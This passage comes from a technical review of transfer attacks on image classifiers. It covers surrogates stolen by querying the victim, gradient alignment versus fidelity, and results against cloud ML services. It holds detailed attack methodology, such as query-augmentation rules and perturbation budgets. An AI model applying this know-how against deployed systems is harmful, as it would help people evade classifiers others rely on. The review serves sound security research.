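Papers define targeted transfer differently. Katzir and Elovici count any case where the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, even if no one chose that label. The usual definition requires the victim to give the label the attacker chose. Using that definition, Wang, Ge and colleagues found rates on VGG-16 from 6.2% to 80.5% across nine attacks, all with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack with the lowest rate succeeded on the surrogate every time. The older finding that targeted examples rarely keep their label when transferred therefore depends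 heavily on the attack.

### Two controls

The random-noise check shows whether the victim is simply fragile only if the noise is as large as the adversarial perturbation. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so the fairest noise moves each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. Noise drawn uniformly from the allowed range would be only half as large on average.

One of Katzir and Elovici's experiments shows why fragility is a concern. They made adversarial examples on a neural network trained on MNIST and tested them on 100 other networks and 100 random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees. The average transfer rate was 8% for the networks and 74% for the forests. The forests are much less like the surrogate than the other networks are, so similarity can't explain the difference. The forests may be easier to disturb, and a noise control would have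 helped to test this.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also argue that a change of 16/255 may damage the image's content and so cause errors in any model. They recommend smaller budgets and targeted goals as stricter tests. Their results don't show whether damage explains the high transfer rates. The rate should fall with a smaller budget whether the errors come from damage or from a real weakness the models share, because a smaller budget also weakens perturbations that exploit such a weakness. PGD transferred only 6.2% of the time under the same 16/255 limit, so the size of the change can't fully explain OPS's 71.9%. Testing noise of equal size would be a more direct check, though it wouldn't rule out damage from more structured patterns.

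Even a perfect noise control can't show that stealing the model improved transfer. Based on earlier studies, Katzir and Elovici put the usual success rate of surrogates trained on public data at around 30–70%. A stolen surrogate with a 65% transfer rate may therefore be no better than one trained without querying the victim.

The second control is a surrogate trained on public data without querying the victim. Suppose that, in the worked example, noise makes the victim misclassify 110 images and adversarial examples from this surrogate make it misclassify 540. Examples from the stolen surrogate cause 600 errors, far more than noise does, but extraction accounts for only 60 of them, or 6 percentage points. Without the no-query control, the experimenter might credit extraction with nearly all of the effect.

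The control model should have the same architecture and starting weights as the stolen surrogate, and should be evaluated with the same attack, budget and test images. If the queries were public images that already had labels, the cleanest control is trained on those images with their original labels, so that only the source of the labels changes. The starting weights matter because a surrogate that begins from ImageNet weights already contains a good deal of knowledge from public data. Only 18 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed state which weights the surrogate started from.

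An attacker without queries could also pick a better surrogate than the obvious one. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained Swin transformer, PGD's average transfer to undefended victims at 16/255 rose from 6.2% to 78.5%, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of victims. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that letting attackers choose defended surrogates as well as undefended ones multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet. A study that compares its stolen surrogate only with a weak public model will overstate how much the queries helped.

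Suya and colleagues expect extraction to improve black-box attacks by supplying better surrogates, but they didn't test this. The many transfer results for surrogates trained without querying the victim are mainly useful as baselines.

### Surrogates that differ only in their random start

Two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and training procedure can still produce adversarial examples that fool different victims. Katzir and Elovici tested this by training networks that differed only in their random initial weights.

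The MNIST experiment used 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and tested them on the 100 networks, which matched the surrogate in everything but initial weights. The untargeted transfer rate averaged 8%. With VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 100 source images, it averaged 36%. Much of the variation between examples came from the source image. On MNIST, the standard deviation of an example's transfer rate was 0.18 across all examples but averaged only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. A small or unusual set of test images could therefore shift the reported rate considerably.

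These rates are low partly because the attack, like DeepFool in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests, finds points very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. A stronger attack would probably have transferred more often.

Katzir and Elovici then trained two surrogates on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and used each to attack the same 100 victims with identical attack settings. In 80% of the untargeted results, the two surrogates' examples both succeeded or both failed, so changing the random start altered the outcome about one time in five. That agreement is better than chance, since two independent attacks that each succeed 36% of the time would match in about 54% of cases. But many of the matches were examples that fooled no victim, and without those, agreement fell to 27%. The corresponding figures for targeted transfer were 82% and 14%. The 27% and 14% figures somewhat exaggerate the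 disagreement, because the filter removes only matches.

Two surrogates can succeed on different images and still have the same average transfer rate, so agreement on single examples doesn't show how much the average varies between surrogates. Low agreement does suggest that one surrogate per condition is too few. With 1,000 images and a transfer rate near 60%, sampling error is about 3 points either way, not counting variation between training runs. Anyone claiming that soft labels or a matching architecture added 5 points should train several surrogates per condition and report the spread.

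Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers can't predict whether a given example will transfer, and that transfer is therefore not much of a threat where failure has serious consequences for the attacker. For someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for example, even an 80% chance of success is too low. The argument is reasonable for the attackers they tested, who knew the victim's training data, and in most of the experiments its architecture, but never saw its answers. A stolen surrogate, however, is trained on the victim's answers, which contain information about the victim's own decision boundaries, including those that resulted from its random initialization. Jagielski and colleagues made near-exact copies that achieved 100% transfer, which shows that enough of this information can remove the uncertainty, at least for small networks.

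### Faults in published comparisons

Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that assume the attacker knows less. In one case, a published attack used four surrogate models and needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for a baseline that used none. Suya and colleagues gave the baseline the same surrogates. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then ran the baseline only on the images where these failed. This simple change cut the baseline's average to 117 queries, about a tenth of the published attack's, with a 100% success rate.

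They also criticise tests so easy that they don't separate good attacks from bad ones. With a large perturbation budget, nearly every attack they tried succeeded almost 100% of the time against standard models. Halving the budget to 8/255 pushed some below 60%, and against an adversarially trained victim the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 points. Likewise, if attacks made with a stolen copy and with a public model both succeed 99% of the time, the test was probably too easy to show whether extraction helped.

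Testing attacks under the same conditions can change their ranking. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compares more than 30 methods and reports that some earlier conclusions may not hold up in practice. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that some published methods did not beat established baselines.

Fewer studies measure transfer from stolen surrogates, and their setups vary even more. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers they reviewed by what the attacker knows about the victim's data, outputs and architecture, which gives 24 combinations. They consider papers comparable only within the same combination, and no combination has more than 11. The 12 papers that report transfer use perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.9. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the choice of budget may affect the scores more than the stealing method does,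 and conclude that published transfer scores can't be used to rank attacks. More reliable evidence comes from experiments that change one property of the surrogate and keep the victim, attack, budget and test images fixed.

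## The argument that fidelity improves transfer

The usual argument for high fidelity is that if surrogate and victim agree on almost all test inputs, their decision boundaries should be similar, so the same small changes should push an input across both. Adversarial examples made on the surrogate should therefore fool the victim. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes almost exactly this argument. Papernot and colleagues also attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, and Jagielski and colleagues seem to reason similarly when they assert that fidelity makes more examples transfer.

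The argument is appealing partly because an attacker can estimate fidelity by holding back some of the victim's answers from training and comparing them with the surrogate's. But it works only if label agreement is evidence of gradient similarity, so it helps to know first how much gradient similarity an attack requires.

### How the surrogate's gradient affects the victim's loss

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this for small changes to the input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss at an input and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. A small change $\delta$ raises the victim's loss by about $\delta^\top g$. The attacker doesn't know $g$, so they take the $L_2$ step of length $\epsilon$ that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, which is $\delta = \epsilon\,\hat g/\lVert\hat g\rVert_2$. Substituting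 gives

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_2} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_2\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

$R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and victim's gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if the surrogate's direction would lower the victim's loss. A white-box attacker has $R = 1$ and raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. An attacker with a surrogate achieves a fraction $R$ of that increase, and needs a budget of $\epsilon/R$ to match it.

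Suppose the victim's gradient has length 4 and its loss must rise by 2 before the predicted label changes. A white-box attacker needs a budget of 0.5. An attacker using a surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 needs a budget of 5, ten times as much. Spread evenly over a 784-pixel image, that is a change of 0.18 per pixel instead of 0.018.

An alignment of 0.1 is still well above chance. The cosine between two random directions in 784 dimensions typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.036. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical difference is about 0.003. Two models can therefore have a clear statistical relationship while one is still a poor guide for attacking the other.

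Under an $L_\infty$ budget the attacker takes the FGSM step on the surrogate, and the victim's loss rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1\,(2w-1)$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the victim's gradient, and $w$ is the share of that sum on pixels where the surrogate has the right sign. The white-box attacker has $w = 1$, so $2w-1$ corresponds to $R$ in the $L_2$ case. If $2w-1$ is 0.1, then $w$ is 55% and the attacker again needs about ten times the white-box budget. Unlike in the earlier toy case with equal weights, the attack can still work when the surrogate is wrong on most pixels, if it is right on the ones that affect the victim most.

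These formulas are reliable only for small steps or nearly linear models, so a budget ten times larger may do better or worse than they predict. They also suggest that attacks that stop just past the surrogate's boundary would transfer poorly even if the victim's boundary were no further away, because with straight boundaries such a step covers only a fraction $R$ of the distance to the victim's boundary.

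Fidelity doesn't appear in either formula. The attacker chooses $\epsilon$, and $\lVert g\rVert$ depends only on the victim. Under this approximation, a better copy can therefore improve transfer only by improving the alignment.

### Full agreement without transfer

The first step of the argument, from agreement to similar boundaries, fails in a simple case. Suppose each input has two features, $a$ and $b$, and both always equal the true label (+1 or −1) in the data. The victim outputs $\mathrm{sign}(a)$ and the surrogate outputs $\mathrm{sign}(b)$. They agree on every input in the data, so fidelity is 100%.

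The surrogate's gradient has no component along $a$. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1.5, the attacker moves the input $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -0.5)$. The surrogate now gives the wrong label, but the victim's answer stays the same because $a$ hasn't changed. The victim's answer stays the same for every input and budget, so the transfer rate is zero.

The two boundaries are at right angles. All the data lie in two opposite corners of the plane, where the models agree, and the data don't determine what either model does in the other two corners. More queries from the same data wouldn't help the attacker, because the models differ only on inputs where $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs. Jagielski and colleagues measured lower agreement on adversarial images than on test images, which looks like a milder version of the same problem.

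In this example the attacker would do better to ignore the surrogate and move the input in the direction from one class's average to the other's. That changes both features, moving $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.5, -0.5)$, which fools both models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives sufficient conditions for such perturbations to transfer, and identifies tasks on which adversarial examples don't transfer.

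### Full transfer without full agreement

High fidelity isn't necessary for transfer either. Suppose each input is a number $z$ drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and its true label is $\mathrm{sign}(z)$. The victim always outputs the true label. The surrogate outputs $\mathrm{sign}(z-0.4)$, so it disagrees with the victim when $z$ is between 0 and 0.4. This is a fifth of the inputs, so fidelity is 80%.

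The attacker shifts each input by 1.5 against its true label, and every resulting example fools both models. A positive $z$ ends up between −1.5 and −0.5, which both models label negative, and a negative $z$ ends up between 0.5 and 1.5, which both label positive.

The surrogate's boundary is in the wrong place, but its gradient has the correct direction, so the alignment is 1 on every input. Moving its threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 would reduce fidelity to 55% but leave the direction unchanged, because shifting a boundary changes labels without changing gradients. The attacker would then have to shift inputs by up to 1.9 to fool the surrogate itself. In the two-feature case, the boundary rotated rather than shifted, which changed the gradients without changing any label in the data.

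A stricter kind of agreement does guarantee alignment. Let $h$ be the difference between the two models' losses near an input. Suppose that $|h|$ is at most $\eta$ at every point within a distance $\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$ of the input, and that the gradient of $h$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Then the two gradients at the input differ by at most

$$\lVert \hat g - g\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2\beta\eta}$$

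If the surrogate's and victim's losses agree to within $\eta$ everywhere near an input, their gradients there must be close, because otherwise the losses would drift more than $\eta$ apart within a short distance. Let $\beta$ bound how fast the difference between the gradients can change. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 2$, the gradients differ by at most 0.2, and if the victim's gradient has length 4, their cosine similarity is above 0.99. This is roughly why attacks made on a near-exact copy transfer so well. But the guarantee requires the losses to agree all around the input, and test fidelity only measures whether the labels agree at the test points.

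### Boundaries and directions in trained networks

Adversarial examples may transfer more reliably between trained networks than between these invented ones. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that, in any direction from a data point, the boundaries of two models are closer to each other, on average, than the point is to the boundary. A step that goes well past one model's boundary will therefore often cross the other's as well. The shared weakness is also broad, since the examples that transferred between two fully connected networks trained on MNIST filled a 25-dimensional space.

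It is easier to accept that networks with similar boundaries have similar weaknesses if each network has many weak directions. According to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the changes needed to cross an ordinarily trained network's boundary became visible only beyond about the 50th dimension of the space searched, compared with about the 20th for an adversarially trained network. An attacker could use any of these dozens of directions that the surrogate helps to find, even if it isn't the victim's weakest.

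Neither finding depends on stealing, however, so they make the argument's conclusion more plausible without giving fidelity the credit.

### What predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested the first-order account on telling 8s from 9s in MNIST. They used five learning algorithms, from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and trained each with weak and with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model smooth. They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on up to 5,900 others. They never queried the victims to train the surrogates.

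All the victims had clean error rates between 1% and 3%. The surrogates trained on the full 5,900 images were probably about as accurate, in which case each agreed with every victim on roughly 94% or more of the test images. Yet the average gradient alignment ranged from 0.12 to 0.88, so high agreement evidently did little to determine alignment.

Two pairs of linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary, show how alignment combines with the size of the victim's gradient. The attacks had an $L_2$ budget of 1. The ranges cover surrogates trained on either a fifth or all of the images.

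| Regularisation of both models | Gradient alignment | Victim error, white-box attack | Victim error, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.14 | 96% | 9–15% |
| Strong | 0.88 | 19% | 13–14% |

Transferred attacks cause similar error on the weakly and strongly regularised victims, but for different reasons. The weakly regularised victim has steep gradients, so even a badly aimed attack has some effect. The strongly regularised victim is hard to fool, but the surrogate's attack is nearly as effective as a white-box attack. Within each learning algorithm, the weakly regularised victim had larger gradients and was easier to attack. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between algorithms, since the model with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

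Across all pairs of gradient-based models, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the transferred error to the white-box error. The rank correlation, which only compares orderings, was 0.72. Alignment also had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity of the two models' perturbations, but this is less informative because the attack computes its perturbations from the gradients. The pairs all come from ten types of model, so there are fewer independent observations than pairs.

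A second experiment used Drebin, a collection of Android apps, and let the attacker disguise malware by adding features to it. The correlation between alignment and the error ratio was 0.69, and the rank correlation was 0.48. The attacker's budget was the number of added features, but the cosine is exactly the right measure only for $L_2$ budgets. This mismatch may account for some of the difference.

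The third quantity they define is the variability of the surrogate's loss, $V = \mathbb{E}[L^2] - \mathbb{E}[L]^2$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over surrogates trained on different samples of data. If the loss at an input changes a lot from one sample to the next, an attack that climbs to a peak of the surrogate's loss may land where the victim's loss has no peak. Smoother surrogates had less variable losses and transferred better. At an $L_2$ budget of 2, attacks from the strongly regularised SVM produced an average error of 64–69% across the victims, compared with 22–41% for the weakly regularised one. Both SVMs had low clean error, so an attacker comparing their test performance would have had little reason to choose the one that transferred better.

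*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of transfer in realistic computer-vision settings, reports that a surrogate of suitable depth can outperform both simpler and deeper ones. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that attacks from other surrogates can transfer better than those from a surrogate with the victim's architecture and training procedure. A surrogate's robustness also seems to be a poor guide to how well its attacks transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* compares the two for defended CIFAR-10 surrogates and finds correlations only between −0.5 and 0.5. That comparison used ten models, one from each tenth of the ranking, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

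Some victim models are so fragile that gradient alignment hardly matters. Random forests have no useful gradients to align with, yet in the digit experiment, attacks from most surrogates raised their error from 2% to about 50% at an $L_2$ budget of 1. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated 8 from 9 by whether one pixel was above 0.002, so an attack that changed the pixel from 0 to 0.028 flipped its output. This fragility may also explain why Katzir and Elovici saw so much more transfer to forests than to networks. On Drebin, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

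### Shared features as an explanation

A defender of the fidelity argument can reply that the two-feature counterexample is contrived, because real models don't split up the useful features so that one uses only $a$ and the other only $b$. Models trained on similar data should learn similar features and therefore have the same weaknesses.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label, and $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

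$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are both positive. A useful feature that fails the second test at every positive $\gamma$ is non-robust. In the counterexample, $a$ and $b$ are both perfectly useful, but a change of 1.5 reverses either of them, so both are non-robust at that budget. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness, so a model will use any predictive pattern it can find, including ones that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and that a perturbation which reverses those features will fool both.

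A small calculation supports the reply in the two-feature case. Suppose both models are linear, with a score of $w_a a + w_b b$, and gradient descent trains them on data where $a = b$. Every update then changes $w_a$ and $w_b$ by the same amount. If the victim starts with weights $(1, 0)$ and the surrogate with $(0, 1)$, and training adds 5 to each weight, they end at $(6, 5)$ and $(5, 6)$, and their alignment rises from 0 to 0.98. The counterexample requires models that ignore a predictive feature, and training doesn't produce them in this case.

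The main evidence that non-robust features are real is an experiment with deliberately mislabelled images. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a class at random, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. To a person, nearly all the labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on these images alone, and it classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class of ordinary images, and the new network learned them.

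This shows that networks can share non-robust features, but not that any two networks give them similar weight, which is what alignment measures. The weakly regularised SVMs learned from samples of the same data and still had an alignment of only 0.14. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features, so shared features needn't explain every attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and uses this to make targeted examples that transfer well. If that is right, models that have learned the same visible patterns would be even more likely to share weaknesses.

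The reply also creates a problem for the fidelity argument, because it weakens the reason for stealing a surrogate. If transfer comes from features that any model would learn from similar data, a stolen surrogate is more likely to work, but one trained on public images without querying the victim should have those features too.

### Evidence from stolen surrogates

Papernot and colleagues compared the gradients of an MNIST victim directly with those of nine surrogates. They recorded the sign of each pixel's gradient in both models over many images and tested whether the signs were statistically independent. The test statistic ranged from 61,403 to 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs, so the gradients were clearly related. But the statistic doesn't measure how useful the relationship is. The surrogate with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate, 75.7%, while the one with the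 highest score had a transfer rate of 61.2%. Their maps of sign agreement for one surrogate are more suggestive. Agreement near the centre of the image, where the digits are, increased over successive rounds of querying and retraining, as expected if extraction improves alignment.

They also conclude that a surrogate's accuracy is not strongly correlated with transfer, because their least accurate traffic-sign surrogate transferred at least as well as the others. Their MNIST results are less clear. Across the nine surrogates, the published accuracies and transfer rates have a correlation of about 0.88, but most of this comes from one surrogate that was best on both measures and three without convolutional layers that were worst on both. The other five had accuracies between 75% and 79%, and within that range accuracy did not usefully predict transfer.

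Zhao and colleagues test this more directly, reporting fidelity and transfer for surrogates with the same architecture and number of queries. They pretrained each surrogate on unlabelled images in one of four ways before querying the victim 2,000 times. Autoencoders learn to compress and reconstruct images, and denoising autoencoders learn to reconstruct them from corrupted copies. SimCLR and MoCo learn to recognise when two altered images come from the same original. The table gives the share of all FGSM examples that the victim misclassified, on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

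| Dataset and pretraining | Fidelity | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | Transfer, ε = 0.06 | Transfer, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 41.3% | 18.4% | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, denoising autoencoder | 45.0% | 16.8% | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 70.2% | 42.7% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 76.4% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| STL-10, autoencoder | 36.8% | 7.8% | 20.0% | 73.8% |
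| STL-10, denoising autoencoder | 38.2% | 7.9% | 19.2% | 66.7% |
| STL-10, SimCLR | 62.4% | 12.4% | 32.0% | 75.2% |
| STL-10, MoCo | 74.5% | 12.1% | 32.8% | 77.2% |

Surrogates with much higher fidelity also transfer much better. On CIFAR-10, the SimCLR and MoCo surrogates had fidelity at least 25 points higher than the autoencoder surrogates, and their transfer rates were at least 24 points higher at both smaller budgets. Smaller differences in fidelity don't predict which surrogate transfers better. The denoising autoencoder had slightly higher fidelity than the plain one on CIFAR-10, but its transfer rate was 8 points lower at $\epsilon = 0.06$. On STL-10, MoCo's fidelity was 12 points higher than SimCLR's, but their transfer rates at that budget were less than a point apart.

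At $\epsilon = 0.15$ the four transfer rates on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal. All are close to 90%, which is also the error rate of a classifier that ignores the image when there are ten equally common classes. Pretraining also changes which features the surrogate has available, not only its fidelity, so the better transfer of SimCLR and MoCo could come from better features rather than closer agreement with the victim.

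Transfer rates also differ between the two datasets by more than fidelity can explain. The MoCo surrogates had nearly the same fidelity on both, 76% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on STL-10, but at $\epsilon = 0.06$ their adversarial examples transferred 83% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% on STL-10. The attacker queried the victim's own training images on CIFAR-10 but a different set of photographs on STL-10. This fits the idea that shared data matter more than agreement, but the victims and the images also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of shared data.

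## The number and choice of queries

In the two-feature example, only queries away from the original data can reveal that the victim relies on $a$ and the surrogate on $b$. Once the attacker adds the altered input $(1, -0.5)$ to the training set with the victim's label, a surrogate that relies on $b$ alone no longer fits the training set. A few such queries may therefore improve gradient alignment more than thousands from the original data, possibly without changing fidelity on test images.

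### Growing a training set from a few images

Papernot and colleagues wanted the attacker to need almost no data. They first tried random noise as queries, but the surrogates failed to learn from it, probably because noise is unlike the victim's usual inputs. They instead used Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, which starts from a small set of realistic images and enlarges it in rounds.

In each round, the attacker asks the victim to label the new images and trains the surrogate from scratch on everything collected so far. Then, for each image $x$, the attacker takes the class $y$ that the victim assigned and computes the gradient of the surrogate's output for that class, $F_y$, with respect to the pixels. (The Jacobian is the table of these gradients for all classes.) Every pixel moves by a step $\lambda$, usually 0.1, according to the sign of its gradient, and the new image joins the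 set:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x)) : x \in S_\rho\}$$

The set doubles each round, so $n$ starting images lead to $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. The rule places the new queries in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where it is most useful to know whether the victim's output changes too.

Published descriptions differ on the direction of the step. Papernot and colleagues' formula makes the surrogate more confident in the victim's label. Juuti and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, treat it as an FGSM step, which makes the surrogate less confident and moves the input toward the surrogate's decision boundary. One of Papernot and colleagues' refinements steps in both directions by reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. After nine rounds against a neural network trained on MNIST, this refinement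 raised agreement with the victim from 78% to 89%. They suggest that reversing the sign helps because repeated steps in one direction run out of valid pixel values. Another possible reason is that some of the steps now approach the boundary.

A second refinement limits the doubling by extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen images after the first few rounds. This reduces the queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600, and a surrogate trained with both refinements still agreed with the victim on 83% of test images.

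The best-known test used MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on data the experimenters uploaded, hid its architecture, and returned only labels. The resulting MNIST classifier was 94.97% accurate. The experimenters trained two surrogates, one starting from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Six rounds take 9,600 queries for the first surrogate and 6,400 for the second.

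The accuracy of the surrogate that started from MNIST images rose from 25% to 80% in four rounds, then levelled off at 81.20%. The other surrogate was 41% accurate after four rounds and 67.00% after six. FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.3$ fooled the victim 84.24% of the time when made on the first surrogate and 78.72% when made on the second. The 14-point gap in accuracy produced a gap of less than 6 points in transfer.

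These rates may depend heavily on the particular victim. On a victim that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the same method achieved only 22.35% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST networks and got 24.4% at a budget of 64/255 (about 0.25). In their tests, random noise of similar size fooled the victim 7.5% of the time. The surrogate therefore supplied useful directions, but 84% is not a typical result for this method at moderate budgets.

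### When further rounds stop helping

Papernot and colleagues also attacked MNIST classifiers they trained on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. Both victims were about 92% accurate, and each surrogate started from 100 images. The table gives the share of 10,000 FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.3$ that each victim misclassified. Logistic regression is a linear classifier with a softmax output.

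| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The paper's headline misclassification rates of 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google come from logistic surrogates trained with 800 queries. Increasing the number of queries to 6,400 added 9 to 13 points for the neural surrogates but only 0.2 and 3 points for the logistic ones. Against Google's model, the logistic surrogate did best with 2,000 refined queries, so choosing better queries helped more than tripling their number.

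About 8 points of every rate in the table could be errors that the victims make on unaltered images. The Amazon victim was a logistic regression, and linear models are easy to fool at this budget. Because the rates are already near 97%, further queries could raise them only slightly in this test.

In a separate test on the local victim, extra training rounds improved transfer by 3% to 9% for perturbation budgets up to 0.3, but reduced it by less than 1% at 0.4 and above. Papernot and colleagues had expected transfer to keep rising with each round, as the surrogate was trained on more of the victim's labels. The least accurate traffic-sign surrogate, which transferred at least as well as the others, was trained with half as many queries. It also had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of query count.

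Step size matters more than these results suggest. Tripling $\lambda$ to 0.3 changed the surrogate's accuracy by no more than 3% but cut transfer at $\epsilon = 0.25$ from 22.35% to 10.82%. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, transfer fell by only 3 points. Juuti and colleagues used a different rule for making queries and found instead that larger steps improved transfer on both digits and traffic signs. The best step size probably depends on the method.

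How the victim was trained can outweigh all of these factors. Papernot and colleagues trained two MNIST victims on FGSM examples as a defence, one with a budget of 0.15 and the other with 0.3, and attacked both with a budget of 0.3. Examples made on the surrogate fooled the first victim 38.5% of the time, while examples made with the victim's own gradients fooled it only 10.1% of the time. This shouldn't happen if the first-order account is accurate, since no surrogate gradient can give a better attack direction than the victim's own. Papernot and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking, in which a defence flattens the victim's gradients near ordinary inputs without removing the weakness further out. The surrogate's gradients weren't flattened in this way, so they were more useful for the attack. But only 1.3% of the surrogate's examples fooled the second victim, even though 94%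 of them fooled the surrogate.

### Natural images and synthetic ones

Juuti and colleagues separated the contribution of real images from that of synthetic queries. They attacked a network trained on MNIST, which was 98% accurate, and one trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, which was 95% accurate. The attacker began with a few real images per class and generated the rest of the queries.

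They compared several ways of generating queries. Untargeted FGSM, their version of Papernot and colleagues' rule, tends to move every image towards the nearest other class, so successive queries cluster in the same places. A second method picks a random class for each new query and moves the image towards it in several small steps. A third, which doesn't use the surrogate, randomly shifts the brightness or colour of the whole image.

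The table shows the results on traffic signs. Agreement is a macro-averaged F-score, an average over classes in which rare signs count as much as common ones. The transfer rates are for targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 64/255.

| Queries | Total | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural images per class | 430 | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| 50 natural images per class | 2,150 | 47% | 25% |
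| 10 per class, plus steps towards random classes | about 110,000 | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| 10 per class, plus random colour shifts | about 110,000 | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same agreement, but the surrogate trained on synthetic queries transferred more than three times as often. In the last two rows, which have the same number of queries, the surrogate with 15 points more agreement transferred a third as often. This is the clearest evidence so far that higher fidelity doesn't always come with more transfer, and the choice of queries explains why. Colour shifts help the surrogate cope with differences in lighting between photographs, which is useful on test images, but they don't test the directions that an attacker will later use.

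The comparison has two weaknesses. The transfer rates come from the natural starting images, which the attacker had already queried, so they may be too high for new images. The second row used a momentum attack, while the others used a plain iterated one. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 57 points. The contrast is also specific to targeted attacks, since untargeted transfer on traffic signs was already at least 98% with either kind of synthetic query.

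Natural images raise fidelity with far fewer queries than synthetic ones. Increasing them from 5 to 50 per class raised agreement by 23 points on MNIST, to 93%, and by 29 points on traffic signs. The MNIST gain took 450 extra queries, whereas about 102,000 synthetic queries raised agreement from 82.9% to 97.9%. But those synthetic queries also raised targeted transfer from 6.5% to 39.3%, compared with the 16% reached using 50 natural images per class and hard labels. On traffic signs, targeted transfer levelled off after 20 to 30 natural images per class. Juuti and colleagues think this is because GTSRB contains many photographs of the same physical sign, so later images added little.

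An attacker who uses no natural images does badly on both agreement on real inputs and targeted transfer. Juuti and colleagues tested an older method that starts from random noise and searches for points near the decision boundary. Its surrogate learned the victim's behaviour on inputs that don't occur in normal use. It had the highest agreement with the MNIST victim on random inputs, but its agreement on real digits was only 6.3% and its targeted transfer was 1.1%.

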